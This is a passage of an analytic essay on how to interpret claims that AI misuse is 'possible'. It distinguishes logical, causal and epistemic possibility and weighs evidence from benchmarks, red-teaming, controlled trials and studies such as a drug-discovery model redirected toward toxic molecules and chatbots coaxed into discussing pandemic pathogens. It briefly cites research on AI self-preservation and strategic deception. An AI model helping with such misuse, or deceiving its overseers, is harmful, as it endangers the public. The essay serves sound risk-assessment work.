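# Logical and Causal Possibility in Assessing AI Misuse Risk

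## What it means to say that a misuse of AI is possible

"AI could help someone build a biological weapon" is a claim about misuse, which in AI safety means the intentional use of an AI system to cause harm. Developers and governments weigh claims of this form when they decide how to test a system, whom to give access to it and which requests it should refuse. Much of the disagreement over such claims comes from the word "could". Someone who utters the sentence may mean any of these things:

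1. The idea of an AI system helping someone build such a weapon contains no contradiction.
2. The laws of nature permit it.
3. A particular person or group, with a particular AI system and in a particular period, has or can get everything the job takes.
4. For all we know, it will happen.
5. It has some definite probability, perhaps one high enough to worry about.

A person can accept the first two and reject the third, or accept the fourth and have no view on the fifth. People arguing about the sentence cannot make progress until they agree on which of these they are arguing about.

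### Five kinds of possibility

Philosophers have long studied how the meanings of "can" and "cannot" shift. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) opens with ten "cannot" and "could not" sentences, each apparently true on some reading. For example, nothing can travel faster than light, because a law of nature forbids it. One cannot get from London to New York in less than an hour, because nobody has built a plane that fast. You cannot leave the palace, because the doors are locked. Fred cannot be the killer, because the evidence clears him. In a dialogue in the same entry, Caesar and Cleopatra are both right when he says he could have left the palace, since the doors were unlocked, and she replies that he could not have, since he had promised to meet her there.

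We can treat a kind of possibility as compatibility with some set of facts, S. An event is possible relative to S if S does not rule it out. Adding facts to S can remove possibilities but never create them, so anything possible relative to a set is also possible relative to its subsets.

A scenario is logically possible in the strict sense if it contains no contradiction, even if it breaks the laws of nature. Almost every scenario meets this standard, including one in which a man flaps his arms and flies to the Moon. It is also logically possible that someone with no training, laboratory or materials asks a chatbot for a weapon and has one the next morning. An assessor therefore learns nothing about the risk of a misuse from the fact that it is logically possible.

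Possibility under the laws of nature, which philosophers call nomic or physical possibility, adds those laws to the set. This rules out the arm-flapping flight but still leaves a great deal possible. *Physical, Empirical, and Conditional Inductive Possibility* (2025) gives the extreme example of a completely empty world, which is consistent with the laws of most physical theories and is therefore physically possible on the received view, although the paper denies that it is possible in any empirical sense. A state of affairs can be consistent with the laws of nature even if no one can bring it about from present conditions.

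From here on, **causal possibility** means that a given actor, at a given time, has or can get everything the route to the harm requires, including capability, materials, tools and motive. This is stronger than the sense many philosophers use, which requires only consistency with the laws of nature. In their sense, it is causally possible for a village bakery to launch a satellite next week, since no law of nature forbids it. Under the stronger definition, the bakery must also have, or be able to get by then, the rocket, the engineers, the money and the wish to do it.

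In this report, a misuse of AI has **logical possibility** if someone can describe a route to the harm that contradicts neither itself nor known science. The strict sense of the term requires no such route, so it would include a weapon simply appearing on a kitchen table. Because the working definition depends on biology, chemistry or computer science, it is provisional in a way that the strict one is not. Known science may be wrong or may have a gap where the route runs. AI risk work has no fixed convention for either "logical possibility" or "causal possibility", so writers who use the two terms should define them.

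The first three kinds form a chain:

causally possible for some actor ⇒ permitted by the laws of nature ⇒ free of contradiction

None of these implications holds in reverse. Philosophers dispute whether the laws of nature could have been different, but on either view whatever the laws permit is free of contradiction. Impossibility does carry over in the opposite direction. If a route breaks a law of nature, no one can use it, whereas one group's lack of a laboratory rules out the route only for that group.

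A proposition is epistemically possible, or possible "for all we know", when a given body of information does not rule it out. This kind of possibility does not fit anywhere on the chain. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Modality* illustrates it with Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. For all anyone knows, the conjecture could be true or false, yet on the usual view of mathematics one of the two is impossible. So epistemic possibility does not entail even logical possibility. Nor does logical or even causal possibility entail epistemic possibility. Suppose a group once had everything it needed for an attack, and we know that it disbanded without trying. The attack was causally possible for the group then, but it is not epistemically possible for us now that the attack took place.

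It is harder to say whose information counts. The entry retells a case from the philosopher Ian Hacking in which the mate of a salvage ship misreads an old log and concludes that a wreck may lie in a certain bay. Nobody knows anything to the contrary, but a more careful reading of the log shows that the ship sank at least thirty miles further south. Hacking says the mate spoke falsely, and some philosophers conclude that what "might" be true depends on information people could easily get as well as information they already have. An assessor who writes that a group might, for all anyone knows, include a trained microbiologist is in the mate's position if the group's file is at hand but unread. Reading the file may rule out the possibility even though nothing about the group has changed.

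According to one theory that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, a proposition *p* is epistemically possible for someone if its probability, given what that person knows, is at least some threshold *x*. This would explain why two people who agree on the odds of an attack can disagree about whether it "could" happen, since one may set *x* at one in a hundred and the other at one in a million.

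Probability in this sense measures the assessor's information. An assessor may reasonably give a group a 5 per cent chance of success without knowing that the group lacks a necessary skill and cannot acquire it in time. The harm is then causally impossible for that group, even though the estimate was reasonable given what the assessor knew. Some philosophers also recognise chances that belong to the world itself, such as an atom's chance of decaying. An event with a non-zero chance of this kind can happen, but assessors of misuse rarely have access to such chances. Causal possibility at most rules out a zero chance, so an assessor needs a separate argument to conclude that a group that could cause harm probably will.

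### Lewis on "can"

*The Paradoxes of Time Travel*, by the philosopher David Lewis (1976), contains the best-known account of why the meaning of "can" shifts. Lewis argues that a time traveller both can and cannot kill his own grandfather, without contradiction. On his account, when we say that something can happen, we mean that it is compatible with certain facts, and the context determines, sometimes only loosely, which facts those are.

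Lewis's example is speaking Finnish. An ape cannot speak Finnish because of the anatomy and workings of its larynx and nervous system. Lewis can, if we hold fixed only the corresponding facts about his own. But he has never learned the language, and if we also hold that fact fixed, he cannot speak it. Each answer is correct given the facts held fixed, but it is a mistake to shift from one to the other.

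Arguments about AI misuse can easily shift between different senses of "can". Suppose a chatbot gives correct answers to hard questions in virology. If we consider only the user's access to those answers, the user can now do things that were out of reach before. If we also consider that the user has no hands-on training and no laboratory, the same user cannot do them. Two assessors may therefore disagree about whether a misuse is possible because they are considering different sets of facts.

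Garrett (2026) criticizes Lewis's account in *Concluding Notes on "The Paradoxes of Time Travel"*. He reads "compatible" as "logically compatible" and points out that speaking Finnish is logically compatible with never having learned it. This seems easy to repair by holding fixed the ordinary facts about how people learn languages, along with the fact that the person never learned Finnish. His other objection, that "not all compatibilities yield abilities", is harder to answer. Garrett's speaking Finnish is logically compatible with Trump's being President, but it would be absurd to conclude that, relative to that fact, Garrett can speak Finnish.

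A route to misuse is causally possible when everything it needs is in place or within reach. Finding no obstacle in the available information does not establish this. If an assessor knows four facts about a group, none of them about its equipment, an attack can be compatible with all four even though the group lacks the equipment to carry it out.

Garrett also quotes a complaint from the philosopher James Van Cleve. A man menaced by a crocodile wants to know whether he can escape, and telling him that he can relative to some facts and can't relative to others doesn't help him. The complaint is fair, and an assessor can largely meet it by holding fixed every condition the route depends on, as it stands in the period in question. The outcome itself must not be among the conditions held fixed. Garrett imagines a garden gate that stood open all day on 1 May 1921, and a passer-by who had the means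 and opportunity to close it. The passer-by could have closed the gate, and the fact that it stayed open shows only that nobody did.

Garrett reports that Lewis, in notes found after his death, tried a different account, in which a person is able to do something if no obstacle stands in the way. An obstacle is something that would cause failure and that "wouldn't go away if things were just a little different". Garrett objects that this misses inabilities with no causal obstacle, such as the inability to sit and stand at once. The idea is still useful for thinking about misuse. A rule requiring every supplier to check every customer is an obstacle if suppliers obey it, whereas a shop assistant who happens to feel suspicious one day is just bad luck for the buyer.

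The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) distinguishes *general* from *specific* ability. A trained tennis player who is miles from a court, with no racquet, has the general ability to serve. When she is on the service line with a ball and racquet, she also has the specific ability. Causal possibility is close to specific ability, but it also requires motive. A hospital virologist may have the skill and the laboratory but no wish to hurt anyone. She is able to do harm, but the harm is not causally possible for her in the sense used here, because the route needs someone who intends it. This sounds odd in ordinary English, which is a good reason to list motive separately, so that readers can see it and ask what would follow if it changed.

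The other distinction is between ability and luck. The philosopher Anthony Kenny argued that a hopeless darts player who hits the bullseye once in a lifetime does not have the ability to hit it. In ordinary use, "ability" implies some control over the outcome. An assessor of catastrophic harm should require less control before calling a misuse possible, because a weapon that works by luck can still cause that harm. The probability estimate should account for how often attempts would succeed.

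### The claim with its variables showing

Lewis's lesson suggests that a claim of causal possibility should carry its relevant facts with it. Written out, it has this form:

> With AI system *M*, actor *A* could bring about harm *H* during period *T*, given conditions *C*.

The statement is true if at least one route to *H* exists for which *A* has, or can get during *T*, everything the route needs. In symbols, with *r* ranging over routes to *H* and *N(r)* for the list of things that route *r* needs:

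$$\exists r\ \forall x \in N(r):\ \text{Has}(A,x)\ \text{or}\ \text{Get}(A,x,T \mid M,C)$$

A misuse of AI is possible if at least one complete route leads to it. To show that it is impossible, an assessor therefore has to find something missing on every route, including routes that nobody has thought of yet.

"Can get" is itself a claim about possibility, so the definition would be circular if the phrase were left vague. It must be defined in terms of what *A* already has. Starting from there, some series of steps must end with *A* holding the missing item while enough time remains in *T* to use it. *A* must also be able to get all the missing items together. A group that could afford either the equipment or the materials, but not both, fails the test even though it could get each one alone.

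In one invented case, *A* is two people with undergraduate degrees in biology, some savings and no laboratory, and *M* is a publicly released chatbot with its safeguards on. *T* is the next twelve months, and *C* includes the present rules on who may buy what. The opening sentence about biological weapons then becomes a claim that someone could investigate and might find to be false. If *A* were instead a state programme with its own laboratory, the answer might be different, whatever *M* is. If *T* were ten years, the prices and rules in *C* would change during that time. If all four are left unspecified, the claim is only that some system could help some person at some time under some conditions, which is hard to deny and gives nobody a reason to do anything in particular.

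### The basic terms of misuse assessment

Most terms in misuse assessment refer to one of these variables. The **threat actor**, *A*, is the person or group that an assessor assumes will attempt the harm, specified by skill, resources, motive and time. "A novice" is not specific enough, because a novice with a year to spare and a helpful friend who works in a laboratory differs considerably from one with neither.

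A system's **capability** is what it can do on a task when someone prompts and equips it competently. It describes only the *M* in the statement. An **enabling condition** is anything else the harm requires, such as laboratory space or a victim who answers the phone.

The **baseline** is what the same actor could do without the AI system under study. That actor still has search engines, textbooks, acquaintances and other software, so the baseline is seldom zero. **Uplift** is how much access to the system changes the actor's performance from that baseline. If 10 in 100 such actors would finish a task without the system and 15 in 100 with it, the uplift is 5 percentage points.

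Uplift comes in degrees, but a harm is either causally possible or not, and a system can provide uplift without making any harm newly possible. It may improve the results of people who could already do the harm, or it may greatly improve performance at one step while the harm remains impossible because some other necessary condition is missing.

**Marginal risk** is the change in expected harm that an AI system causes, compared with a world that lacks it. Expected harm is the size of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up:

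$$\text{marginal risk} = E[\text{harm} \mid \text{world with } M] - E[\text{harm} \mid \text{world without } M]$$

Marginal risk covers everyone whose behaviour the system changes, including people who use it for defence, so an assessor cannot infer it from the uplift to a single threat actor. If an uplift study finds a large effect for a kind of actor that does not exist and never will, that effect adds nothing to the marginal risk.

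## Which kind of possibility a piece of evidence supports

Once a claim specifies its system *M*, actor *A*, harm *H*, period *T* and conditions *C*, an assessor can describe the evidence in the same terms and compare the two. For example, a newspaper might claim that chatbots could help terrorists poison a city's water, and cite a test in which a chatbot answered 80 per cent of a set of chemistry questions correctly. In the claim, *A* is a terrorist group and *H* is poisoned water, but the test involved only researchers typing in questions and produced only answers. The test is evidence about *M*, and the newspaper needs other evidence for *A*, *H*, *T* and *C*.

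The assessor should make this comparison first, before judging the quality of the study, because even a flawless benchmark is evidence only about answers to questions. They write down who did what, with which system, under which conditions and with what result, then mark each part of the claim that the evidence does not address.

### Six types of evidence

A written scenario describes how a harm could come about. If experts check each step against known science and find no error, the scenario establishes logical possibility in the working sense. It cannot establish that anyone has the means, because its author can invent whatever resources the characters need, such as a laboratory. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's framework that counts a catastrophic risk as "plausible" if someone can identify a causal pathway to it and define at least one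 threat scenario that testers could simulate. Despite the word "causal", a risk can pass this test even if no actor has what the pathway requires. The test is a sensible way to choose which risks to study, but "plausible" here does not mean "fairly likely".

Scenarios are also useful because analysts cannot give a probability to an event that nobody has thought of, as *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) emphasizes. The paper models its approach on an American programme that asks insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary radioactive car bomb in Atlanta, specified down to the street corner and the wind speed. The detail helps the insurers work out their losses, but it is not evidence that the attack will happen. Each added detail makes the scenario less probable, although a detailed story often feels more likely than a vague one. Carpenter and colleagues want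 one group to write the scenarios and an independent group of underwriters to estimate probabilities and losses.

A benchmark score measures performance on a fixed set of tasks, so it is evidence about capability. It can mislead even about capability, since the system may have seen the answers in training or may exploit a quirk of the questions, such as the longest option tending to be correct. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a policy brief, adds that benchmark performance does not always mean reliable performance in the real world. Benchmarks are further limited as evidence about misuse because they don't involve a threat actor, and an amateur may not know what to ask.

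In expert red-teaming, specialists pose as hostile users and try to get harmful help from the system. One success shows that the system can give that help to someone like them. But an expert knows which questions to ask and notices when an answer is wrong, so the success is weak evidence about what a novice could do.

The most direct way to measure uplift is a controlled trial, in which researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the AI system so that they can attribute a difference in results to the system. However, the researchers also supply many things a real actor would have to find. If they give a student a chatbot and access to a laboratory, and the student completes the task, they learn what the student can do with both, but not whether the student could have got into a laboratory without their help.

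A realistic exercise tests more of the steps towards misuse together, and sometimes people outside the study respond to it. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) describes one in which Kreps and Kriner tested whether a bad actor could use a language model to fake the opinions of constituents. They sent letters to 7,132 American state legislators, some written by people and some by AI, and the legislators answered the AI letters only a few per cent less often. Because real offices answered, the experiment comes close to establishing that this deception is causally possible for anyone with the researchers' means and a wish to deceive. Nobody could ethically run an equivalent experiment with a weapon, so exercises about weapons have to stop at a plan or replace the dangerous step with something harmless, and their results do not cover what they leave out.

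Finally, recorded incidents are the best evidence of causal possibility, because whatever has happened was possible for the person who did it at the time. The assessor still has to describe the incident accurately. If police arrest a man who asked a chatbot about explosives, the record establishes only that he asked. If a fraudster used a chatbot and stole money, the theft was possible for him, but he might have managed it without the chatbot.

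| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Written scenario | A route exists on paper, if experts have checked it | Whether any actor could follow the route; how likely the harm is |
| Benchmark score | The system's capability on the tasks tested | Whether a user could draw on that capability and act on the result |
| Expert red-teaming | The system can give a certain kind of help at least once | Whether it does so reliably; whether a novice could get and use the help |
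| Controlled trial | Uplift for the people tested, on the task tested | Whether real actors resemble them and could get what the researchers supplied |
| Realistic exercise | Several steps work together, or outsiders respond as an actor would hope | Any step that the researchers skipped or simulated |
| Recorded incident | This actor could do what the record describes | Whether AI made the difference; how many cases nobody noticed |

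### Plausibility, performance and observed use

In their PPOu framework, Goldstein and Sastry sort the methods for assessing misuse into three stages. Given a system *X* and a malicious use *Y*, they ask whether *X* can do *Y* at all (plausibility), how well *X* does *Y* (performance), and whether people use *X* to do *Y* in practice (observed use). The framework covers only the likelihood of misuse, and a summary for policymakers from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, leaves severity to other research.

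At the plausibility stage, red-teamers probe the system, sometimes with help from other AI models. One success is enough to establish plausibility, but it is not strictly necessary. For example, if a system can design new, harmless chemicals, Goldstein and Sastry think it may be plausible that it could design harmful ones. They also suggest a safety margin, so that a system that falls just short of *Y* may still qualify if extra training or better tools could close the gap. The bar is deliberately low to avoid underestimating a powerful system.

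How strict a standard to apply is a matter of judgement, and the choice can determine the result. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), which is about loss of control, not misuse, rates the plausibility of eight properties, such as self-preservation and strategic deception, under strict, baseline and generous standards. All eight ratings differ between the strict and generous standards. The rating for "agency" goes from "speculative" to "highly plausible" on the same evidence.

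This work has the great advantage that testers can do it before a system's release. Its main weakness is what Goldstein and Sastry call the capability elicitation problem. If red-teamers fail to get *Y* out of a system, they may not have found the right approach. Researchers once improved a model's results by putting "Take a deep breath" in front of the task, and nobody could have been sure beforehand that this would help. A failure is more informative if the testers have trained the system specifically to do *Y*. Employees who believe that their company wants to ship a product may also not look very hard for reasons to delay it.

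The performance stage covers benchmarks, experiments and models of what a bad actor would gain from the system compared with other tools. If a web search yields the same instructions, the gain is small. Goldstein and Sastry also imagine an expensive, unreliable system that produces malware no better than what already exists. Criminals could technically misuse that system, but few would bother. Studies at this stage are limited because their conditions differ from those in the real world. Real actors may have a version of the system without safeguards, and they may face defences that the experiment left out.

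Evidence of observed use comes from company monitoring, investigations by journalists and others, and incident databases. Investigators ask who used the system, what they used it for and how often it happened, and any of the answers may be a surprise. Researchers might worry about terrorists using a chatbot to design a chemical weapon, and then find terrorists using it to plan the timing and logistics of an ordinary attack. Goldstein and Sastry give a precedent from the 1980s, when American analysts feared that publishing encryption source code would let the Soviets break into US networks. That did not happen, and the threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide.

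Evidence from observed use is also incomplete, because many cases go undetected. If those cases differ from the detected ones, collecting more of the detected kind can make the overall picture less accurate. The current record is an unsafe basis for predicting how people will use future systems, since actors who ignored one generation of tools may take up the next.

Plausibility testing provides evidence about logical possibility and about one part of causal possibility, which is whether *M* can do its part in the route. Performance testing provides evidence about how much of what the actor needs *M* can supply when the researchers supply the rest. Observed use shows that an actor with a motive exists and has used the system. Whether it also shows that the harm is causally possible depends on how the assessor defined *Y*. Observed use of *X* for *Y* largely shows this if *Y* is sending fraudulent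 emails, but a log of alarming questions is not yet an observation of *Y* if *Y* is building a weapon.

### From "easier and cheaper" to "likely"

People often treat evidence that a technology removes some obstacle as evidence that someone will use it to do harm. Søren Holm (2017), in *The Bioethicist Who Cried "Synthetic Biology"*, reconstructs an argument of this kind that bioethicists have applied to one new technology after another:

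- **P1.** Some people are bent on mass destruction.
- **P2.** Bioterrorism is one way to achieve it.
- **P3.** Technology X will make it easier for bioterrorists to produce a dangerous pathogen.
- **P4.** It will also make this cheaper.
- **P5.** It will help them hide from the authorities while they work.
- **C1.** So bioterrorists are likely to use technology X for their ends.
- **P6.** A significant bioterrorist attack would be very bad.
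- **C2.** So bioethicists ought to take the risk very seriously.

Holm accepts P1, P2 and P6, which leaves P3 to P5 and the step from them to C1. He thinks writers have given the garage "biohacker" abilities that have little to do with real laboratory work. The imagined biohacker carries out every stage alone, from design to release, without falling ill or making the neighbours suspicious. By contrast, the anthrax attacks attempted by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo in 1993 failed so completely that they came to light only when police investigated the cult after its 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo underground.

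Even if P3 to P5 are true, they do not establish C1, because an attack can become easier and cheaper without becoming likely. If a technology raises the yearly chance of an attack from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand, the attack is ten times as probable but still very unlikely. A task can also become easier and still be too difficult to complete. To support C1, the argument needs the further premise that the technology gives enough help to at least one group that wants to attack, and that this group would then prefer a pathogen to a bomb. C1 could still be true without that premise, since an attack might be likely for reasons the argument omits.

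Holm adds that governments would react to smaller attacks. He reserves "catastrophic" for events that kill at least a tenth of the world's population. An attack that killed a million people would be almost a thousand times smaller than that, but governments would respond with so much surveillance and regulation that further attacks would become much harder. A catastrophic attack would therefore have to come before any major smaller one, which he considers possible but not very likely. This argument assumes that attackers succeed at smaller attacks before larger ones. With a disease that spreads from person to person, the death toll may depend more on the disease than on the attackers' experience, so their first successful attack could be catastrophic.

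Someone who still finds C2 compelling can reply that a rare event deserves attention if it is bad enough. That is right in principle, but applying it requires some idea of how probable the event is, which P1 to P5 do not provide. Holm notes that 842,000 people die each year for lack of clean water, and says that bioterrorism with an average toll of 100,000 a year would rank fairly low by comparison. An attack that killed a tenth of the world's population would have killed about 750 million people when he wrote. If such an attack has a yearly probability of one in a thousand, the expected toll is 750,000 deaths a year, close to the figure for water, but if the probability is one in a million, the expected toll is 750.

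Hopster (2021), in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, usefully limits the reply. He agrees that the worse a possible catastrophe is, the less evidence we need before taking precautions, but he applies this rule only to harms that already meet a minimum standard of evidence. Otherwise any imagined harm could justify precautions if it were bad enough. His example is the fear that 5G networks will ruin people's health. The harm would be enormous, but there is no credible scientific basis for expecting it, so its size does not affect the decision.

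### Mere possibility arguments

In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, the philosopher Hansson (2005) studied how to treat a harm that no one can assign a probability to. He looked at debates about nanotechnology, where both enthusiasts and critics relied on what the technology might one day do. He calls an argument a *mere possibility argument* if it draws its conclusion from the mere possibility that an action will have some consequence. In the negative version, we should not do *A* because *A* can lead to *B*, and *B* should not happen. In the positive version, we should do *A* because it can lead to something good.

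Such arguments are sometimes sound. A visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly finished pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun when someone tells him not to, because it might be loaded. He should obviously listen, even though there is no reason to think it is loaded. It is much less persuasive to argue that research on tiny devices that carry drugs to a diseased organ should stop because the devices may turn out to be toxic after many years. The devices may also cure people whom present treatments cannot, while the visitor gives up nothing comparable by putting down the gun.

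Hansson also points out that we could make an unlimited number of these arguments. Almost any action could set off a social conflict that ends in war, and so could doing nothing. He proposes two tests to remove the arguments that are irrelevant to the choice.

In the test of alternative effects, we check whether *A* could equally well lead to an opposite result that matters at least as much. If someone says that we should not release an AI model because it could help a terrorist start a pandemic, we would also consider whether it could help a laboratory stop one. In the test of alternative causes, we check whether the harm is just as plausible without *A*. If the terrorist could get the same help from a textbook, the argument gives no reason to withhold the model in particular. This second test is a rough way to consider the baseline when nobody can put numbers on it.

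Both tests are easy to abuse. A company can always say that its model might also help prevent pandemics, and then treat that possibility as cancelling out the possible harm. Hansson allows this only if the good effect is at least as plausible and as urgent as the bad one. The tests also apply only when we have no better evidence. If a trial finds that a model greatly helps amateurs with a dangerous task, the argument against release no longer rests on a mere possibility, and a speculative benefit does not cancel it out.

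Hansson (2011) later made the two tests the third of five steps in *Coping with the unpredictable effects of future technologies*. The first step is to look for possibilities that point in different directions, and the second is to ask scientists whether they can refute any of them or make them more specific. The fourth is to judge how serious the surviving arguments are, giving weight to whether the effects would be novel, unlimited in space and time, or disruptive to complex systems. The last is to look for a decision that one could still defend in hindsight.

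### When a possibility counts as real

An argument can withstand all this even though its only support is that nobody has ruled the harm out. Climate science has the same difficulty. Some philosophers doubt that the most complex climate models can give reliable probabilities. They want scientists to report possible outcomes instead, which requires deciding which outcomes count as possible.

Gregor Betz holds that something is possible if and only if it is logically consistent with what we know, and he wants that consistency demonstrated, which is often hard to do. Betz (2016), in *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making*, distinguishes two results that an inquiry might reach. To *verify* a possibility is to show that the hypothesis is consistent with background knowledge, which is less than showing it to be true. To *falsify* a possibility is to show that the hypothesis is false,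 given that knowledge. Many hypotheses, including a good number of misuse scenarios, have been described but neither verified nor falsified as possibilities.

Assessors face a dilemma: they may miss the worst case if they consider only verified possibilities, but they will never finish if they consider every possibility that hasn't been refuted. Betz calls the first approach modal inductivism and the second modal falsificationism. In *What's the worst case?* (2010), he proposes that assessors stop using one word for all types of possibility and tell decision-makers which type they are dealing with.

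In *Epistemic possibilities in climate science*, Joel Katzav (2023) calls a state of affairs a *real possibility* if we do not know that it is not the case and it is compatible with "the basic way things are" in its domain. To be compatible, it must be something that could come about through circumstances and laws or mechanisms like those in the domain. One of his examples is the hypothesis that Antarctica will add more than a metre to sea levels by 2100. The support for this hypothesis goes beyond the lack of a disproof, because the scientists who proposed it described how it could happen and simulated the process. In their account, floating ice shelves melt, the tall cliffs behind them collapse, and each collapse exposes another cliff.

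Katzav's real possibility resembles causal possibility in misuse, where the circumstances are an actor's skills, money and surroundings, and the mechanisms include how people learn laboratory work and how suppliers check their customers. When nobody has ruled out that a group includes a trained microbiologist, this so far reflects only the assessor's information. If the assessor then learns that the group is recruiting in university biology departments, they have identified a mechanism by which it could gain one.

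Real possibility is hard to establish. Betz argues that calling something really possible means claiming both that it is consistent with our knowledge and that our knowledge includes everything that can be known about it. By this standard, anyone who says an attack is causally possible for a group is claiming to have overlooked nothing that could prevent it. Most assessors can honestly say only that they found none missing among the conditions they checked, and they should name those conditions.

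A test that fails to produce an outcome can also mislead. Katzav's later paper, *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science*, notes that the leading climate models of about 2010 could simulate a collapse of the Atlantic's overturning circulation this century only with roughly ten times as much added fresh water as the best estimates of what caused past collapses. Because the models had known limitations, he thinks it would have been irresponsible to ignore the possibility of a collapse on the basis of their results. If a red team cannot get dangerous help from an AI system, the reason may likewise be a limit of the team's methods.

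Dethier (2023), in *Against Possibilist Interpretations of Climate Models*, defends the use of probabilities. According to Katzav, Dethier argues that a model can be reliable even though it idealizes. Katzav replies that he objects because nobody can tell how far the models' errors distort the probabilities, not because the models idealize. Misuse assessors face the same problem if they report a 15 per cent success rate in a trial as a 15 per cent chance that an attacker would succeed. Hopster's compromise is that if we have enough evidence to call a possibility real, we can in principle express that evidence as a probability, though perhaps only as a very wide range.

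### Toxic molecules and a classroom exercise

Two early studies of AI misuse are still a good test of these distinctions. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Fabio Urbina and colleagues took a model that proposed molecules for new medicines and changed it to reward toxicity, which it normally penalized. In less than six hours it proposed about 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, including the nerve agent VX.

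The researchers had made none of the 40,000 molecules that headlines called possible chemical weapons, and for the new ones they had only a prediction of toxicity. The study showed that specialists with their own model and data could quickly redirect it towards harmful designs, but not that anyone could make, store or use what the model designed. The presence of VX on the list is a good sign that the model was finding truly dangerous compounds, but it also suggests that design was not the obstacle, because VX was already known. Aum Shinrikyo had carried out its sarin attack 27 years earlier without any such model. Goldstein and Sastry cited the study in 2024 to illustrate plausibility, which is all its evidence supports. Stronger evidence would require making and testing the molecules, which no responsible laboratory would do to settle a question about risk.

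The second study is Emily Soice and colleagues' 2023 preprint *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* It describes an MIT class in which students without scientific training tried to get chatbots to help them cause a pandemic. The chatbots suggested four potential pandemic pathogens and gave instructions for making them. Soice and colleagues concluded that language models would make pandemic-class agents widely accessible, even to people with little or no laboratory training, as soon as scientists had credibly identified them. The preprint drew attention from policymakers and journalists.

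Goldstein and Sastry observe that the class exercise did not compare the chatbots with other tools, such as Google, so nobody could tell how much the chatbots had added. The students also did not try to make anything. The conclusion about access therefore needed further evidence of what the students could have found without a chatbot and what they could have done with the instructions. Goldstein and Sastry say that it would be premature to draw any conclusion about biosecurity risk from the exercise. That is slightly too strong, since the exercise did show that the chatbots of the time would discuss these matters with people who had no professional reason to ask.

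A later exercise by Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) at the research organization RAND supplied the missing comparison. Teams of researchers played hostile groups planning a biological attack, some with a language model and the internet and others with the internet alone. Carpenter and colleagues report that the model made little difference to the teams' ability to develop viable biological weapons. But the teams only produced plans, so the finding covers only planning. The exercise doesn't prove that chatbots cannot help someone build a weapon, just as the MIT class didn't prove that they can. Both studies also used systems from 2023, and researchers have to reassess the question for each more capable generation.

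## Listing and checking the conditions a harm requires

The RAND teams wrote plans, which are a useful starting point because a real attacker would have to obtain everything the planners took for granted. An assessor can turn a plan, or any other described route, into a table of conditions. The table lists each step, what it needs, and whether the actor has or could get each of those things, with dated evidence for each judgment.

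How finely to split the conditions is a matter of judgement, but a good place to stop is where one observation could show whether a condition is met. "Laboratory work" is too coarse for a single row, because a group may have a room full of equipment and nobody who can use it. Equipment and skill work better as separate rows, since a visit to the room could check the first and a look at someone's training could check the second. There is no need for a row for every flask.

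### Splitting a route into steps

For biological attacks, *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* (2024) uses a ready-made division called the biorisk chain model, which has six steps:

1. **Insight:** someone forms the intention to cause harm.
2. **Idea:** they choose a method and make a plan.
3. **Sequence:** they obtain the biological data.
4. **Biosystem:** they create the physical pathogen.
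5. **Testing:** they find out whether it harms living things.
6. **Dispersal:** they release it.

The paper rates how far time, cost, knowledge, resources and safeguards limit each step. Creating and testing the pathogen rate "high" on all five, while the first three steps rate "low" on everything except the safeguards around sequence data, which rate "medium". These ratings are notional, so they are not evidence about any particular actor, but they suggest which steps to examine. A chatbot that helps only with the first three steps is helping with steps that were already fairly easy.

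The model does not fit every attack. The paper acknowledges that some scenarios skip steps; a group that receives a live culture from a friend, for example, does not need sequence data. The model also has no separate step for growing a pathogen in quantity, which can be a serious obstacle. The paper also assumes that an attack has the same six steps with AI as without it, on the grounds that the tools of the time could not reliably replace a step or make a later one unnecessary. That may have been true in 2024, but an assessor has to check it again for each new system.

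The rows also affect one another. In the paper's example, someone wants to keep voters at home by contaminating a salad bar with *Salmonella*. A more dangerous strain would be harder to acquire and would make people sicker, but the unusual illness might provoke a stronger public health response. If the assessor changes the strain in one row, they have to recheck the other rows.

The biorisk chain ends when the attacker releases the pathogen. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) describes a Misuse Chain that continues past the attack and applies to misuse of any kind. In this chain, an actor acquires the AI and non-AI capabilities needed and carries out the misuse. The misuse then causes harm by some route, such as exposing people to false stories, and afterwards others respond. A propaganda campaign, for instance, needs social media accounts that look authentic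 and a platform that lets the posts spread. Someone who considers only how well a model writes will leave both off the list.

The Misuse Chain is less helpful for identifying exactly what an actor lacks. Anderljung and Hazell designed it to sort ways of preventing misuse, and their "capabilities" stage covers everything from laboratory skill to chemical ingredients. Motive has no stage of its own, although they expect punishment at the response stage to discourage later offenders.

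### Naming what each step needs

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that many AI companies' safety frameworks focus on what a model can do and how it tends to behave. They cover its deployment context and its affordances (roughly, what its surroundings allow it to do) less systematically. An assessor using such a framework will probably have plenty to write about the system *M* but little about the actor *A* or the conditions *C*.

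The Shanghai AI Laboratory and the AI safety organization Concordia AI have a method that requires assessors to describe each risk's deployment environment, threat source and enabling capability. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes risks this way. An enabling capability belongs to the AI system and, despite the similar name, is not an enabling condition.

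In one of the laboratory's cyber experiments, the environment was an isolated test setup in which an AI agent had a computer loaded with security tools, unrestricted internet access and permission to install any software. The threat source was a "semi-knowledgeable" attacker using the agent against known vulnerabilities. The capability was the agent's skill in security, reasoning, coding and tool use. This list lets a reader see which conditions the researchers supplied and ask whether the attacker would have them too. But the three headings are very broad, and money, time and the target's defences have no entries of their own, so the assessor has to remember to include them.

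Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, divides the actor much more finely, into six attributes with four or five tiers each:

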